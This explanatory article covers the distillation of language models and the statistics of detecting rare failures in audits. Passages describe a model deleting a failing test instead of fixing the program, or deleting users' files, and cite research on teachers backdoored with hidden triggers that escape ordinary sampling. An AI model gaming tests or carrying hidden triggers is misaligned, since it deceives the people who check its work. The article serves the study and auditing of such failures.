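# Distilling AI models from teacher outputs, and why rare behaviour is hard to copy

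## What distillation is and what counts as rare behaviour

Knowledge distillation, or distillation, is a way of training one AI model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. The student is usually smaller, so it costs less to run and fits on cheaper hardware. Developers also use distillation to merge several specialist models into one.

Developers judge a student model mostly by its score on tasks that the teacher does well. Wang (2026) argues in *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* that a matching score does not show whether the student kept anything the score does not measure, such as the teacher's behaviour in unusual cases. Suppose a teacher deletes a user's files in one of every 10,000 outputs, while one student never does this and another does it ten times as often as the teacher. Even on a test that checks for deleted files, the two students'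 scores would differ by only about one question in a thousand, and most benchmarks do not check for deleted files.

### A model as a probability distribution

A language model takes a prompt and produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. At each position, the model computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, which can hold more than 100,000 entries. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total. Software then draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This random draw is called sampling, and it is why the same prompt can produce different answers.

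Most systems also have a setting called temperature, a number that divides every logit before the softmax. With three possible tokens whose logits are 5, 3 and 0, a temperature of 1 gives probabilities of 87.6%, 11.8% and 0.6%. At a temperature of 2 they flatten to 69.0%, 25.4% and 5.7%. At 0.5 they sharpen to 98.2%, 1.8% and 0.004%. The least likely token is over a thousand times more probable at a temperature of 2 than at 0.5, so a failure rate measured at one temperature is little help in predicting the rate at another.

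The probability of a whole output is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the prompt *x* and the tokens before it:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × P(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

If every token of a 500-token answer has a probability of 99%, that exact answer has a probability of only 0.7%, because the token probabilities multiply. Kim and Rush (2016), in *Sequence-Level Knowledge Distillation*, found that a translation model for German and English gave an average probability of 1.3% to the sentence that a simple search picked as best. Since nearly every long output is rare as an exact string, the useful measure is the total probability of all the outputs that show some behaviour, or that follow the same plan (the same overall course of action) in different words. When the behaviour is unwanted, its total probability on a stated distribution of prompts is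 the failure rate, written *p* for the teacher and *q* for the student.

### Three forms of distillation

In **sequence distillation**, a developer collects prompts, has the teacher answer them, and trains the student to give a higher probability to each token of those answers. The method needs only the teacher's text, so it works even when the teacher's owner gives customers nothing else. At each position the student receives only the sampled token, so the training data doesn't show that another token had, say, a 30% chance at that position.

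**Logit distillation** passes on the probabilities themselves. The developer takes some text, written by people or by the teacher, and runs the teacher over it to get its probability for every possible next token at each position. Training then pushes the student's probabilities towards the teacher's. *Gemma 2* (2024), Google's report on a family of small open models, gives the quantity to minimise at each position:

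−Σ P_T(x) · ln P_S(x)

Here P_T and P_S are the teacher's and the student's probabilities for token *x*, and the sum runs over the vocabulary. A token with a probability of one in 10,000 enters this sum the first time the text reaches that position, whereas sampling would need about 10,000 draws there to produce it once. The sum covers only the next token, so it leaves out what the teacher would have written after the unlikely one.

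A student can learn to recognise something missing from its training examples through the small probabilities in the teacher's outputs. In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015) trained a large network to recognise handwritten digits, then distilled it into a smaller one using a training set with every 3 removed. The student could learn about 3s only from the small probabilities of "3" that the teacher gave to images of other digits. It misclassified 133 of the 1,010 threes in the test set. That fell to 14 after the researchers raised a single number that controlled the student's overall tendency to answer "3". However, they chose this correction using test results, and the teacher had learned to recognise threes well because they make up about a tenth of ordinary digits.

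In **on-policy distillation**, the student writes the answers instead of the teacher, and the teacher scores each token by the probability it would have given that token at that point. *On-Policy Distillation*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, compares this to a chess coach grading each of a learner's own moves. It compares training on the teacher's text to watching a grandmaster, whose games seldom reach the positions a novice gets into. One example is a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan, where the right answer is zero because they melt. The student treated it as plain arithmetic. The teacher's scores penalised the tokens that began the wrong reasoning but barely penalised the wrong final answer, because it followed predictably from the earlier tokens.

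In on-policy distillation, the teacher can score just the token that the student chose, as in Thinking Machines' experiments, or every token in the vocabulary at that position. Either way, it gives feedback only along sequences that the student generates, so it never scores the later tokens of a sequence that the student doesn't start.

Thinking Machines also point out that sampled text gives an unbiased estimate of the teacher's distribution, so sequence and logit distillation on the teacher's outputs have the same objective. This is true on average over endless samples, but a training set is finite. If a behaviour occurs once in 10,000 outputs, its estimated frequency from 1,000 outputs will usually be zero because none of them will contain it.

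### Origins and present use

Distillation predates current language models. Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) showed how to compress an ensemble, a large group of models that make predictions jointly, into one smaller and faster model, and called this model compression. Hinton and colleagues developed the idea in 2015 and called it distillation. They trained the student on the teacher's full set of probabilities, which they called soft targets, and raised the temperature during training so that small probabilities counted for more. In their example, a good classifier that sees a picture of a BMW gives "garbage truck" a tiny probability, yet one far higher than the probability it gives "carrot". The student can learn something about how the teacher generalises from that ratio. In 2016, Kim and Rush applied the method to whole sentences. They used beam search, a procedure that looks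 for the teacher's most probable output, where most people would now sample. Beam search would be a poor choice for copying rare behaviour, because it discards every output except the one it ranks as most probable.

Developers use all three forms for large commercial and open models. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, distilled its reasoning model R1 into smaller models by training them on text that R1 generated. Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes logit distillation for models of "Flash" size and below, storing only a shortened list of the teacher's probabilities to save space. *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), on Alibaba's open models, describes training the smaller models first on teacher-written answers and then through on-policy distillation. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports merging more than ten specialist teachers into a single student through on-policy distillation, using each teacher's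 probabilities over the whole vocabulary.

### Measuring the gap between two models

The usual measure of how far a student is from its teacher is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL. For a distribution P and a distribution Q over the same outcomes *c*,

KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(c) · ln( P(c) / Q(c) )

The KL is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The order of the distributions matters because the average is weighted by the first one's probabilities. If P is the teacher and Q the student, the forward KL, KL(P ‖ Q), averages over the teacher's outputs, and the reverse KL, KL(Q ‖ P), averages over the student's.

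Two outcomes are enough to show the difference. Let the teacher fail on 10% of outputs and the student on 1%.

- Forward: 0.10 × ln(0.10/0.01) + 0.90 × ln(0.90/0.99) = 0.230 − 0.086 = 0.144 nats
- Reverse: 0.01 × ln(0.01/0.10) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.90) = −0.023 + 0.094 = 0.071 nats

If the student never failed, the forward KL would be infinite, because the teacher sometimes produces outputs to which the student assigns zero probability. The reverse KL would be only 0.105 nats. Total variation and Hellinger distance are always finite. If the teacher instead fails once in 10,000 outputs and the student once in a million, the student's failure rate is too low by a factor of 100, but the forward KL is only 0.00036 nats and the reverse KL 0.00009.

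Logit distillation is equivalent to minimising the forward KL. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* that the sum in the Gemma formula equals the forward KL plus the teacher's entropy, a measure of how spread out the teacher's probabilities are. Training the student does not change the teacher's entropy, so reducing the sum reduces the forward KL by the same amount.

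The unit of a published KL matters, because it may be measured per token or per output. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (Agarwal, Vieillard and colleagues, 2023) averages the divergence over the tokens of an output, as is common. The forward KL between whole outputs is instead the per-token divergences summed over the output, averaged over text that the teacher wrote. For 500-token answers, 0.001 nats per token therefore comes to about 0.5 nats per answer, which is large compared with the example above.

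At a single position, the direction of the KL divergence and the source of the preceding text are separate choices. *Divergence controls entropy in distillation* (2026) tests all four combinations by distilling larger Qwen3 models into a 0.6-billion-parameter one on mathematics problems. The direction of the KL affects what a student learns when it cannot match the teacher exactly.

### Three kinds of rarity

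People call a model's behaviour rare for different reasons, and the reasons call for different remedies.

One kind of rare behaviour is an unlikely next token. After "The capital of France is", a model might give "Paris" a probability of 98% and spread the other 2% over the rest of its vocabulary. Those unlikely tokens make up the token tail. Most of them are harmless. For example, "the" could lead to "the city of Paris", which is the same answer. An output can also be rare without containing any unlikely tokens. If a model makes fourteen successive choices between two equally likely tokens, any particular sequence has a probability of one in 16,384. The token tail can still cause failures because an answer contains many tokens. If each position has a one-in-a-million chance of a token that sets off a failure, an answer of 1,000 tokens fails about once in a thousand times.

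Rare behaviour can be **an unlikely response to an ordinary prompt**. For example, a programmer might ask a coding model to make a failing test pass. The model nearly always fixes the program, but once in 10,000 attempts it deletes the test. Because the prompt is the same every time, finding the bad response requires either sampling repeatedly or making that response more likely.

A behaviour can be a teacher's normal response to a prompt and still be rare, because the prompt itself is rare. Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues (2026) created this case deliberately in *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation*. They trained teachers to refuse any request that contained a trigger, such as the word "BadMagic" or the number 86465, and to answer normally otherwise. With a trigger made of everyday words such as "name", "difference" and "many", their two teachers refused 99% and 100% of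 the triggered requests.

Deleted tests and triggered refusals both belong to the behaviour tail, the whole outputs or actions that a model seldom produces. One formula covers both. When a failure happens on only one kind of prompt, the overall failure rate is the share of prompts of that kind times the failure rate on them. When it happens on several kinds, the products add up. Very different situations can give almost the same total:

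| Where the failure occurs | Share of prompts | Failure rate on those prompts | Overall failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any prompt | all | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Requests in an uncommon programming language | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Prompts with a trigger | 1 in 10,000 | 99 in 100 | about 1 in 10,100 |

Sampling ordinary traffic would not distinguish these, but targeted testing would. A tester who knows the trigger can put it into 100 prompts and expect 99 refusals, whereas sending 100 ordinary prompts to the model in the top row gives a 1% chance of seeing a failure. The triggered case becomes hard to test when nobody knows the trigger.

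The formula also shows why a failure rate is meaningful only for a given distribution of prompts. The share in the second column depends on the users, so it can change overnight even if the model doesn't. If someone learns the trigger and types it into every request, the failure rate in the last row rises from one in 10,100 to 99%.

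## Copying what the teacher usually does

Suppose a teacher asked to speed up slow programs stores results for reuse in 70% of its outputs, rewrites the main loop in 20%, and switches to a faster library in 10%. A developer who sees only the outputs can identify the most common plan from a few dozen of them and estimate its share from a couple of thousand.

### How many samples the common plans need

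Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the average of a random sample lands far from the true average. For *n* independent values that all lie between *a* and *b*, the probability that their average falls short of the true average by *t* or more is at most

exp( −2nt² / (b − a)² )

To compare A with B, score each output +1 if it follows A, −1 if it follows B and 0 if it follows C. The true average is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50. Plan B ties with A or beats it only if the sample average is zero or less, which is a shortfall of at least 0.50. The scores span a range of 2. The same method works for C, where the gap is 0.60. With 40 samples:

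- B ties with or beats A: at most exp(−2 × 40 × 0.50² / 2²) = exp(−5) = 0.67%
- C ties with or beats A: at most exp(−2 × 40 × 0.60² / 2²) = exp(−7.2) = 0.07%

The two add up to less than 0.8%, so A comes out as the most common plan with more than 99% confidence. The inequality overestimates the chance that B catches up with A, which is actually closer to one in 5,000.

The number of samples needed depends heavily on the gap between the two shares. If A had a share of 45% and B 40%, the same inequality would require about 3,700 samples to tell them apart with 99% confidence. Confusing them would be a small mistake, though, because the two plans are almost equally common.

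Estimating the share of A takes more samples than identifying it. With 2,000 samples the standard error, the typical size of the random error, is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 2,000) = 0.0102, or about one percentage point

About 95% of samples give an estimate within 1.96 standard errors of the truth, or 2.0 percentage points here. Hoeffding's inequality alone would guarantee only a margin of 3.0 points. Halving the error takes a sample four times as large.

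Sequence distillation makes this estimate without anyone counting plans. The training loss is lowest when the student's probabilities match the frequencies in the sample. If 29 of 40 outputs follow plan A, 8 follow plan B and 3 follow plan C, a student that fits them perfectly will choose A 72.5% of the time, B 20% and C 7.5%.

### Why real students need few examples

A real student has to carry out plan A as well as choose it, and 40 examples would not teach a model to program from nothing. The model has usually learned most of that skill already in pretraining, the long first stage in which it learns to predict huge amounts of text. *LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested how much pretraining matters by training two models of the same size, an older and a newer one from Alibaba's Qwen series, on the same 800 worked solutions to mathematics problems. The newer model then scored 63.3%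 on AIME 2024, a contest of 30 problems for American high-school students, while the older one scored about 10%. *LIMO* attributes the difference to what the newer model had learned in pretraining.

Each example also contains a lot of training signal. The outputs that DeepSeek used to train its students averaged more than 5,000 tokens, so 1,000 outputs of that length give the student five million next-token predictions. But an output that follows one plan for 5,000 tokens is still a single sample of the teacher's choice of plan, so the 1,000 outputs contain only 1,000 independent samples of that choice. The student therefore learns much more from long outputs about how to carry out a plan than about how often the teacher chooses it.

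Habits that recur within outputs are easier still to pick up. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training R1-Zero, a forerunner of the teacher R1, through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training makes the rewarded ones more probable. The researchers counted words such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify" in R1-Zero's reasoning, as signs that it was rechecking its work, and found that their frequency rose five- to sevenfold during training. If a teacher rechecks its work this often, the habit appears repeatedly in a few hundred of its outputs, sometimes several times in one answer, so a student trained on them has many examples to learn from.

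### Dataset sizes and student scores

DeepSeek trained six students, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), on about 800,000 outputs, going through the data two or three times. The teacher, with 671 billion parameters, scored 79.8% on AIME 2024. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6%, and the smallest scored 28.9%.

Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used far less data in *s1*. They collected 59,000 questions, had one of Google's reasoning models answer them, and kept 1,000 examples chosen for quality, difficulty and variety. Training on these raised their student's score from 26.7% to 50.0%. The researchers raised it further, to 56.7%, by appending the word "Wait" whenever the student was about to stop reasoning early, which made it continue.

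| Work | Training examples | Student | AIME 2024 before | AIME 2024 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIMO | 800 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 16.5% | 63.3% |
| s1 | 1,000 | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 26.7% | 50.0% |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | about 800,000 | Qwen2.5-32B | not given | 72.6% |

Small differences in this table mean little, because each AIME problem is worth 3.3 percentage points and the same starting model scored ten points higher in one study than in the other. Even so, a thousandfold increase in data seems to have raised scores far less than the first thousand examples did.

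The comparison within *s1* is cleaner because the student and the teacher stay the same. Training on all 59,000 examples gave 53.3%, only one problem better than training on the chosen 1,000, and took 394 GPU hours instead of 7 (a GPU hour is one graphics processor used for one hour). Training on 1,000 random examples gave 36.7%. So a small dataset can be enough, but the choice of examples matters a lot.

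More data still helps some students. In *OpenThoughts*, Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 1.2 million examples. It scored 53% on AIME 2025, about 15 points above DeepSeek's student of the same size. A smaller model probably has more left to learn after pretraining, and 1.2 million examples cover many more kinds of problem than 1,000.

None of these datasets is a random sample of what its teacher does. DeepSeek discarded reasoning that led to wrong answers, and *s1* chose difficult questions. Choices like these help the student's score, but they also change how often each behaviour appears in the data.

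### Volumes in unauthorised campaigns

Developers who want many of a leading model's skills collect far more than 1,000 outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 accounts and over 16 million exchanges to distill Claude models without permission. Anthropic published larger figures in September in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026).

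| Company | Exchanges, February account | Exchanges, September account |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no figure |
| Alibaba | not named | over 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu | not named | over 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | not named | over 400,000 in 20 days |

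These counts come from the accuser and cover different periods. Lawfare's *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* reports that in June Anthropic had put Alibaba's total at 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. A joint advisory issued in September 2026 by the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI gives only billions of tokens across millions of exchanges.

The exchange totals also aren't counts of training examples, because Anthropic says some companies used Claude to grade other models' answers or clean up data they already had. Nor do the totals show how many examples a student needs. Anthropic says that in its own research, distillation significantly improved coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected, but it doesn't say how many fewer.

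Larger sets of outputs are more likely to include rare behaviour. If a teacher does something once in 10,000 outputs, a set of 1,000 will usually contain no examples of it, but a set of 16 million would contain about 1,600, assuming the prompts bring out the behaviour at its usual rate. The campaigns concentrated on coding, tool use and reasoning, so a behaviour that appears only in, say, medical conversations could still be missing.

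### What distillation costs compared with the original training

Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *AI safety techniques leveraging distillation* that copying skills a model learned through reinforcement learning is "much, much cheaper" than the reinforcement learning itself. He expects the difference to be largest when the student is the base model the teacher was trained from, since the student then lacks only what reinforcement learning added. He is interested in copying as a safety technique because it might transfer the teacher's skills without its unwanted traits.

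Distillation takes less computation than reinforcement learning because the student doesn't have to search for reasoning that works. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero with 10,400 steps of reinforcement learning, each using 32 questions with 16 attempts at each, for a total of about 5.3 million outputs. Many attempts failed, especially early on. The reward for each output depended on whether it had a correct answer in the right format, and didn't indicate which of its thousands of tokens had helped. A student in distillation starts from reasoning that already works and learns to imitate every token of it.

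In GPU hours, *DeepSeek-R1* lists 101,000 for R1-Zero, 41,000 for R1 and 5,000 for creating the fine-tuning data. The list leaves out the training of the students, but a rough estimate is possible. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token. For a student with 32 billion parameters that goes two and a half times through about 4.3 billion tokens, this comes to

6 × (32 × 10⁹) × (4.3 × 10⁹) × 2.5 ≈ 2 × 10²¹ operations

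At 40% of the processors' top speed, that is roughly 1,400 GPU hours, or 1% of what R1-Zero and R1 took together.

Thinking Machines tested Greenblatt's claim almost directly. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics through reinforcement learning, then used on-policy distillation to copy the result back into the original model. The copy matched its teacher in 7 to 10 times fewer training steps, and with 50 to 100 times less computation, than reinforcement learning had needed. Alibaba's Qwen3 report compared the two methods on a single student. The student scored 67.6% on AIME 2024 after 17,920 GPU hours of reinforcement learning, compared with 74.4% after 1,800 GPU hours of on-policy distillation from a larger model.

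All these comparisons leave out the cost of building the teacher. That is reasonable for a company that has already built one, or for a customer who pays only for its outputs. In their advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI similarly call DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million misleading, because it leaves out the true cost of data that they say DeepSeek obtained by distilling American models.

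Greenblatt is less sure about pretraining. He thinks distilling a pretrained model probably takes less computation than repeating its pretraining, but he doesn't know how much less. For example, he is unsure whether a developer could distil a base model as good as OpenAI's GPT-4.5 with a fifth of the original computation. His doubt makes sense because a model learns an enormous number of separate facts and skills in pretraining, and a student can imitate only those used in the sampled outputs. He also expects distillation to become less efficient if models do most of their reasoning in internal states instead of text, since the outputs would then contain less information about how the teacher reached its answer.

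### Equal scores, different behaviour

If plans A, B and C all solve the problem, a student that always follows A gets the same score as the teacher, even though the teacher follows B or C 30% of the time. When scores are below 100%, a teacher and a student with the same score can also differ in which questions they get wrong. If each answers 90% of questions correctly, they may fail on the same 10% or on an entirely different 10%, in which case they disagree on 20% of the test.

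Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured this kind of agreement in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, mostly on image classifiers. Their students often differed surprisingly far from the teacher, even when they shared its design and could in principle have matched it exactly. The researchers concluded that training had failed to find the matching solution. They also found that a student that matched its teacher more closely was not always more accurate.

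A score can even improve when there is nothing to copy. In *A Functional Perspective on Knowledge Distillation in Neural Networks*, Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Yannakoudakis (2026) trained over 4,000 small models for images, sound and text, and compared distilled students with two controls. The first control had the same starting parameters as the teacher, learned only from the correct answers, and saw the data in a different order. The second was distilled from a useless teacher that gave every possible answer the same probability.

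On photographs of house numbers, the distilled students' top answer differed from the teacher's on 4.2% of images, against 4.5% for the control that had no teacher. The most accurate students, at 95.7%, were those trained with the useless teacher, which gave every answer equal probability. The best of the properly distilled students reached 95.4%. Equal probabilities carry no information about the images, but they discourage overconfidence, and that seems to have helped accuracy more than the real teacher's outputs did.

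Distillation had a larger effect on a small language model that predicts Shakespeare's text one character at a time. The student's top choice differed from the teacher's 18.2% of the time, compared with 24.6% for the control without a teacher. Most of the new agreement was on mistakes. Agreement rose above the best control by up to 10 percentage points where the teacher was wrong, but by only a little over 2 where it was right. Mason-Williams and colleagues see this as a safety concern because distillation may spread a teacher's errors more readily than its knowledge.

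Some of that imbalance is expected. Two models that learn separately from the same correct answers will already agree on most of the cases that the teacher gets right, so distillation can't add much agreement there. They have less reason to make the same mistakes, so distillation can increase agreement more on the cases that the teacher gets wrong. The imbalance is still a real effect on the student, but it doesn't show that errors are inherently easier to learn.

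Another of their experiments helps show when errors transfer. The researchers trained some image classifiers until they labelled 99.98% of their training images correctly, then used them as teachers on those same images. The students' agreement with the teacher's mistakes on new images rose by only about 0.2 points. It rose by about 12 points with other teachers, which had learned from randomly altered images and labelled only 84% of the training set correctly. A teacher that makes almost no mistakes on the distillation data gives the student little more than the correct labels, even if it makes mistakes on other data.

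These were small models, and their teachers made frequent errors. The Shakespeare model, for example, gets more than 40% of characters wrong. The results therefore show that students pick up frequent mistakes, but they don't show whether students also pick up a failure that occurs once in 10,000 outputs.

Tests that look beyond ordinary accuracy can reveal larger gaps between student and teacher. Wang cites MetaCompress, a testing method for models that work with code, which checks whether a student's outputs relate to the teacher's as a faithful copy's would. It found behavioural discrepancies of up to 62% that accuracy tests had missed. When attackers altered the inputs to cause errors, students' performance fell by up to 285% more than their teachers' did. At that extreme, an attack that lowered the teacher's score by 10 percentage points would lower the student's by 38.5.

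## Counting how many samples a rare failure rate needs

A student that learns from sampled text can copy a failure only if the sample contains it, and an auditor can count only the failures in the outputs they collect. Both need enough outputs for a rare failure to show up. If each output independently fails with probability *p*, the chance that *n* outputs contain no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ.

### From a single failure to a reliable rate

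To see at least one failure with 95% probability, the chance of a clean sample has to fall to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is −2.996, and ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p when *p* is small.

If an auditor has collected *n* outputs and found no failures, solving the same equation for *p* gives an upper limit of about 3/n on the failure rate, as Painsky (2022) shows in *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true rate were 3/n or higher, a sample with no failures would occur at most 5% of the time, so the auditor can rule out such rates with 95% confidence. Regulators require the rule for side effects that no patient in a trial had, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods.

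Measuring the rate takes far more outputs than seeing one failure. The standard error of a measured rate is √(p(1 − p)/n), and dividing that by *p* gives a relative standard error of about 1/√(np) when *p* is small. For this to be 10%, *np*, the expected number of failures, must be about 100, which takes about 100/p outputs.

| Failure rate | Outputs for a 95% chance of at least one failure | Outputs for a 10% relative standard error | Chance of no failure in 10,000 outputs |
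|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 9,900 | practically zero |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 99,900 | 0.005% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 999,900 | 36.8% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 299,572 | about 10 million | 90.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 2,995,731 | about 100 million | 99.0% |

The second column also gives the number of failure-free outputs an auditor needs to set a 95% upper limit on the failure rate, which the rule of three approximates. For a limit of one in 10,000, the auditor needs 29,956 outputs without a failure.

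### A failure rate of one in 10,000

A sample of 10,000 outputs contains one such failure on average, but the actual number varies a lot:

- none: 0.9999^10,000 = 36.8%
- exactly one: 10,000 × 0.0001 × 0.9999^9,999 = 36.8%
- exactly two: 18.4%
- three or more: 8.0%

In 37% of cases, a student that perfectly reproduced the frequencies in this sample would never fail, and in 26% it would fail at least twice as often as its teacher.

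With 30,000 outputs, the chance of entirely missing a failure that occurs once in 10,000 outputs drops to 5%. That is still too few outputs to estimate the rate well, because the expected number of failures is 3, with a standard deviation of 1.7. With a million outputs, the expected number is 100 and the standard deviation is 10, so about 95% of samples of that size contain between 80 and 120 failures. DeepSeek used fewer than a million outputs to distil R1 into six students.

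One observed failure is weak evidence of how common that failure is. If an auditor finds one in 10,000 outputs, the 95% interval for the true rate runs from one in 395,000 to one in 1,800 by the Clopper-Pearson method, which uses exact binomial probabilities. The textbook method, which adds and subtracts 1.96 standard errors, would give a lower limit below zero here and a margin of error of zero for a sample with no failures. Anglin (2026) compared interval methods by simulation in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* and found the textbook method among the least accurate.

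A clean sample can also be weak evidence that a failure is rarer than people feared. A model that fails once in 10,000 outputs has a 37% chance of producing 10,000 clean ones, and a model that fails half as often has a 61% chance. The safer model is therefore only about 1.6 times as likely to produce such a sample. Kaur (2026) calculates in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that it would take 46,049 clean outputs for this ratio to reach ten. The largest of eight public safety test sets that Kaur examined has 2,100 prompts, and a model that fails once in 10,000 outputs would pass all of them 81% of the time. The same test sets are much better at detecting common failures. A model that fails once in 100 outputs has less than a 5% chance of passing 299 prompts, and seven of the eight sets are larger than that.

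These figures assume that the auditor recognises every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to assessing medical treatments, advises readers of a study with no reported side effects to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. If a grader catches only half of a model's failures, the upper limit after a clean sample doubles from 3/n to 6/n.

### When 10,000 outputs count for fewer

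The calculations also assume that the outputs are independent, which several answers to the same prompt usually aren't. If a prompt contains a trigger, all ten answers to it may fail, and if it doesn't, all ten may pass. The intra-class correlation, ρ, measures this as the correlation between two answers to the same prompt. With *m* answers per prompt, the sample is worth about

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

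independent outputs. The denominator is the design effect. For failures, ρ equals the variance of the failure rate across prompts divided by p(1 − p), so it depends on how unevenly the failures are spread.

Suppose an auditor collects ten answers to each of 1,000 prompts. For three models with almost the same overall failure rate, the results differ considerably:

| Where the failure occurs | ρ | Effective sample size | Chance of seeing no failure |
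|---|---|---|---|
| Any prompt, 1 answer in 10,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 36.8% |
| 1 prompt in 100, 1 answer in 100 | 0.01 | about 9,200 | 38.4% |
| 1 prompt in 10,000, 99 answers in 100 | 0.99 | about 1,000 | 90.5% |

Repeating prompts loses almost no information in the first two cases, but in the third the auditor learns little more than they would from one answer to each prompt. An auditor who hasn't yet seen the failure can't know which case applies, so it is safer to use 10,000 different prompts if new prompts are no harder to get than repeated ones. Miller (2024) similarly points out in *Adding Error Bars to Evals* that extra answers to each prompt average out the randomness in a model's responses but don't reduce the error from the choice of prompts. Many answers to one prompt are useful for measuring how often the model fails on that prompt.

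Measured correlations between repeated outputs can be large. In *Who Gets Named* (2026), which examines which people language models name in their answers, ρ was 0.258 with 20 answers per prompt, so 2,400 outputs were equivalent to 407 independent ones. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports that, on one benchmark, a model's ten ratings of the same item carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ratings. These correlations are for common outcomes, so they can't be applied to a rare failure.

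Different prompts can be related too. Miller found that on a reading test with several questions about each passage, the correct standard error was three times the naive one, so the test was only about as informative as one with a ninth as many independent questions. Paraphrases of one prompt cause the same problem. Kaur adds that when a human tester tries a hundred prompts and adapts each one to the last reply, the whole attempt is a single trial, and an independent repeat has to start from the beginning.

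### Estimating the probability of unseen behaviour

The rule of three works for a failure that the auditor has named in advance. To allow for failures that nobody has thought of, an auditor can sort the outputs into types, such as the plan each one follows, and estimate the chance that the next output is of a new type. The Good-Turing estimate of this chance is the number of types that occurred exactly once, divided by the number of outputs. If 25 plans occur exactly once each in 10,000 outputs, the estimated chance that the next output follows an unseen plan is 0.25%.

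To see why this works, take one output out of the sample and check whether its type appears among the others. It will be missing only if that type occurred exactly once, so the share of such outputs shows how often one more output brings something new. Mossel and Ohannessian (2015) give the exact relation in *On the Impossibility of Learning the Missing Mass*. On average, the estimate from *n* outputs equals

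Σ p(x) · (1 − p(x))ⁿ⁻¹

where p(x) is the probability of type *x*. Each term is the chance that *x* is absent from *n* − 1 outputs and then appears in the next one.

Software testers use the estimate to judge how much risk remains after a long test. In an example from *STADS* (2018), a program that generates random inputs ran for a day on a widely used image library. It tried 124.8 million inputs without a crash, and 95 of the paths those inputs took through the code occurred exactly once. The estimated chance that the next input would take a new path was 95 in 124.8 million, or about one in 1.3 million. Since any crash would have counted as a new type, the chance of a crash on the next input could be no higher.

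Types are harder to choose for language models. If every distinct text is its own type, nearly all long outputs occur once and the estimate is close to 100%. If the types are too broad, a failure can fall into a type the auditor has already seen. For instance, deleting a failing test and fixing the program might both count as "made the test pass". The chance of a new failure could then be higher than the estimate, because the failure wouldn't count as a new type.

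Even with well-chosen types, the estimate gives only the total probability of all unseen behaviours, not what they are, how harmful they might be or how the probability divides among them. It can also be too low. If every type in a sample of 10,000 outputs occurs at least twice, the estimate is zero, although the sample could easily have missed a failure with a probability of one in 10,000.

The guaranteed accuracy is poor for rare events. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) restates a bound under which, with 95% confidence, the estimate from *n* outputs is within

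1/n + 2.42 × √(ln(80)/n)

of the truth. For 10,000 outputs that is 5.1 percentage points, and shrinking it to one in 10,000 would take about 2.6 billion outputs. The estimate is often much closer than this. However, Mossel and Ohannessian proved that no method can estimate the unseen probability to within a small percentage of its true value for every possible distribution, however large the sample. Good-Turing does achieve this when the distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that rare types are plentiful and their probabilities fall off slowly.

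Painsky limits the probability of each unseen type instead of their total. For 10,000 clean outputs, the rule of three gives a 95% upper limit of about one in 3,300 for a single named behaviour. For 20 named behaviours, a standard correction raises the limit to about one in 1,700. Painsky's formula needs no list of behaviours, so an auditor can use it without knowing in advance what to look for. It gives a limit of about one in 1,000 for the most probable type that the sample missed, no matter how many types exist, which is about three times the limit for a single named behaviour.

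Good-Turing also gives too low an estimate when successive outputs resemble each other, as the steps of one long coding session do. A rare type may occur several times in a row, so it no longer counts as having occurred once. Nakul, Muthukumar and Pananjady (2026) show in *Next-token functional estimation* that this error may not shrink however many outputs the auditor collects. To fix it, they ignore the outputs shortly after each one when checking whether its type appears elsewhere.

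### Deployment Simulation, a practical case

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (June 2026) introduced Deployment Simulation, which estimates a model's failure rates before release. The developer takes conversations that users had with an earlier model, cuts each one off after a user's message, and has the new model write the next reply. Another model then grades the replies for each unwanted behaviour, and the share of replies that show it is the forecast. After release, the developer runs the same grader on real traffic to check the forecast.

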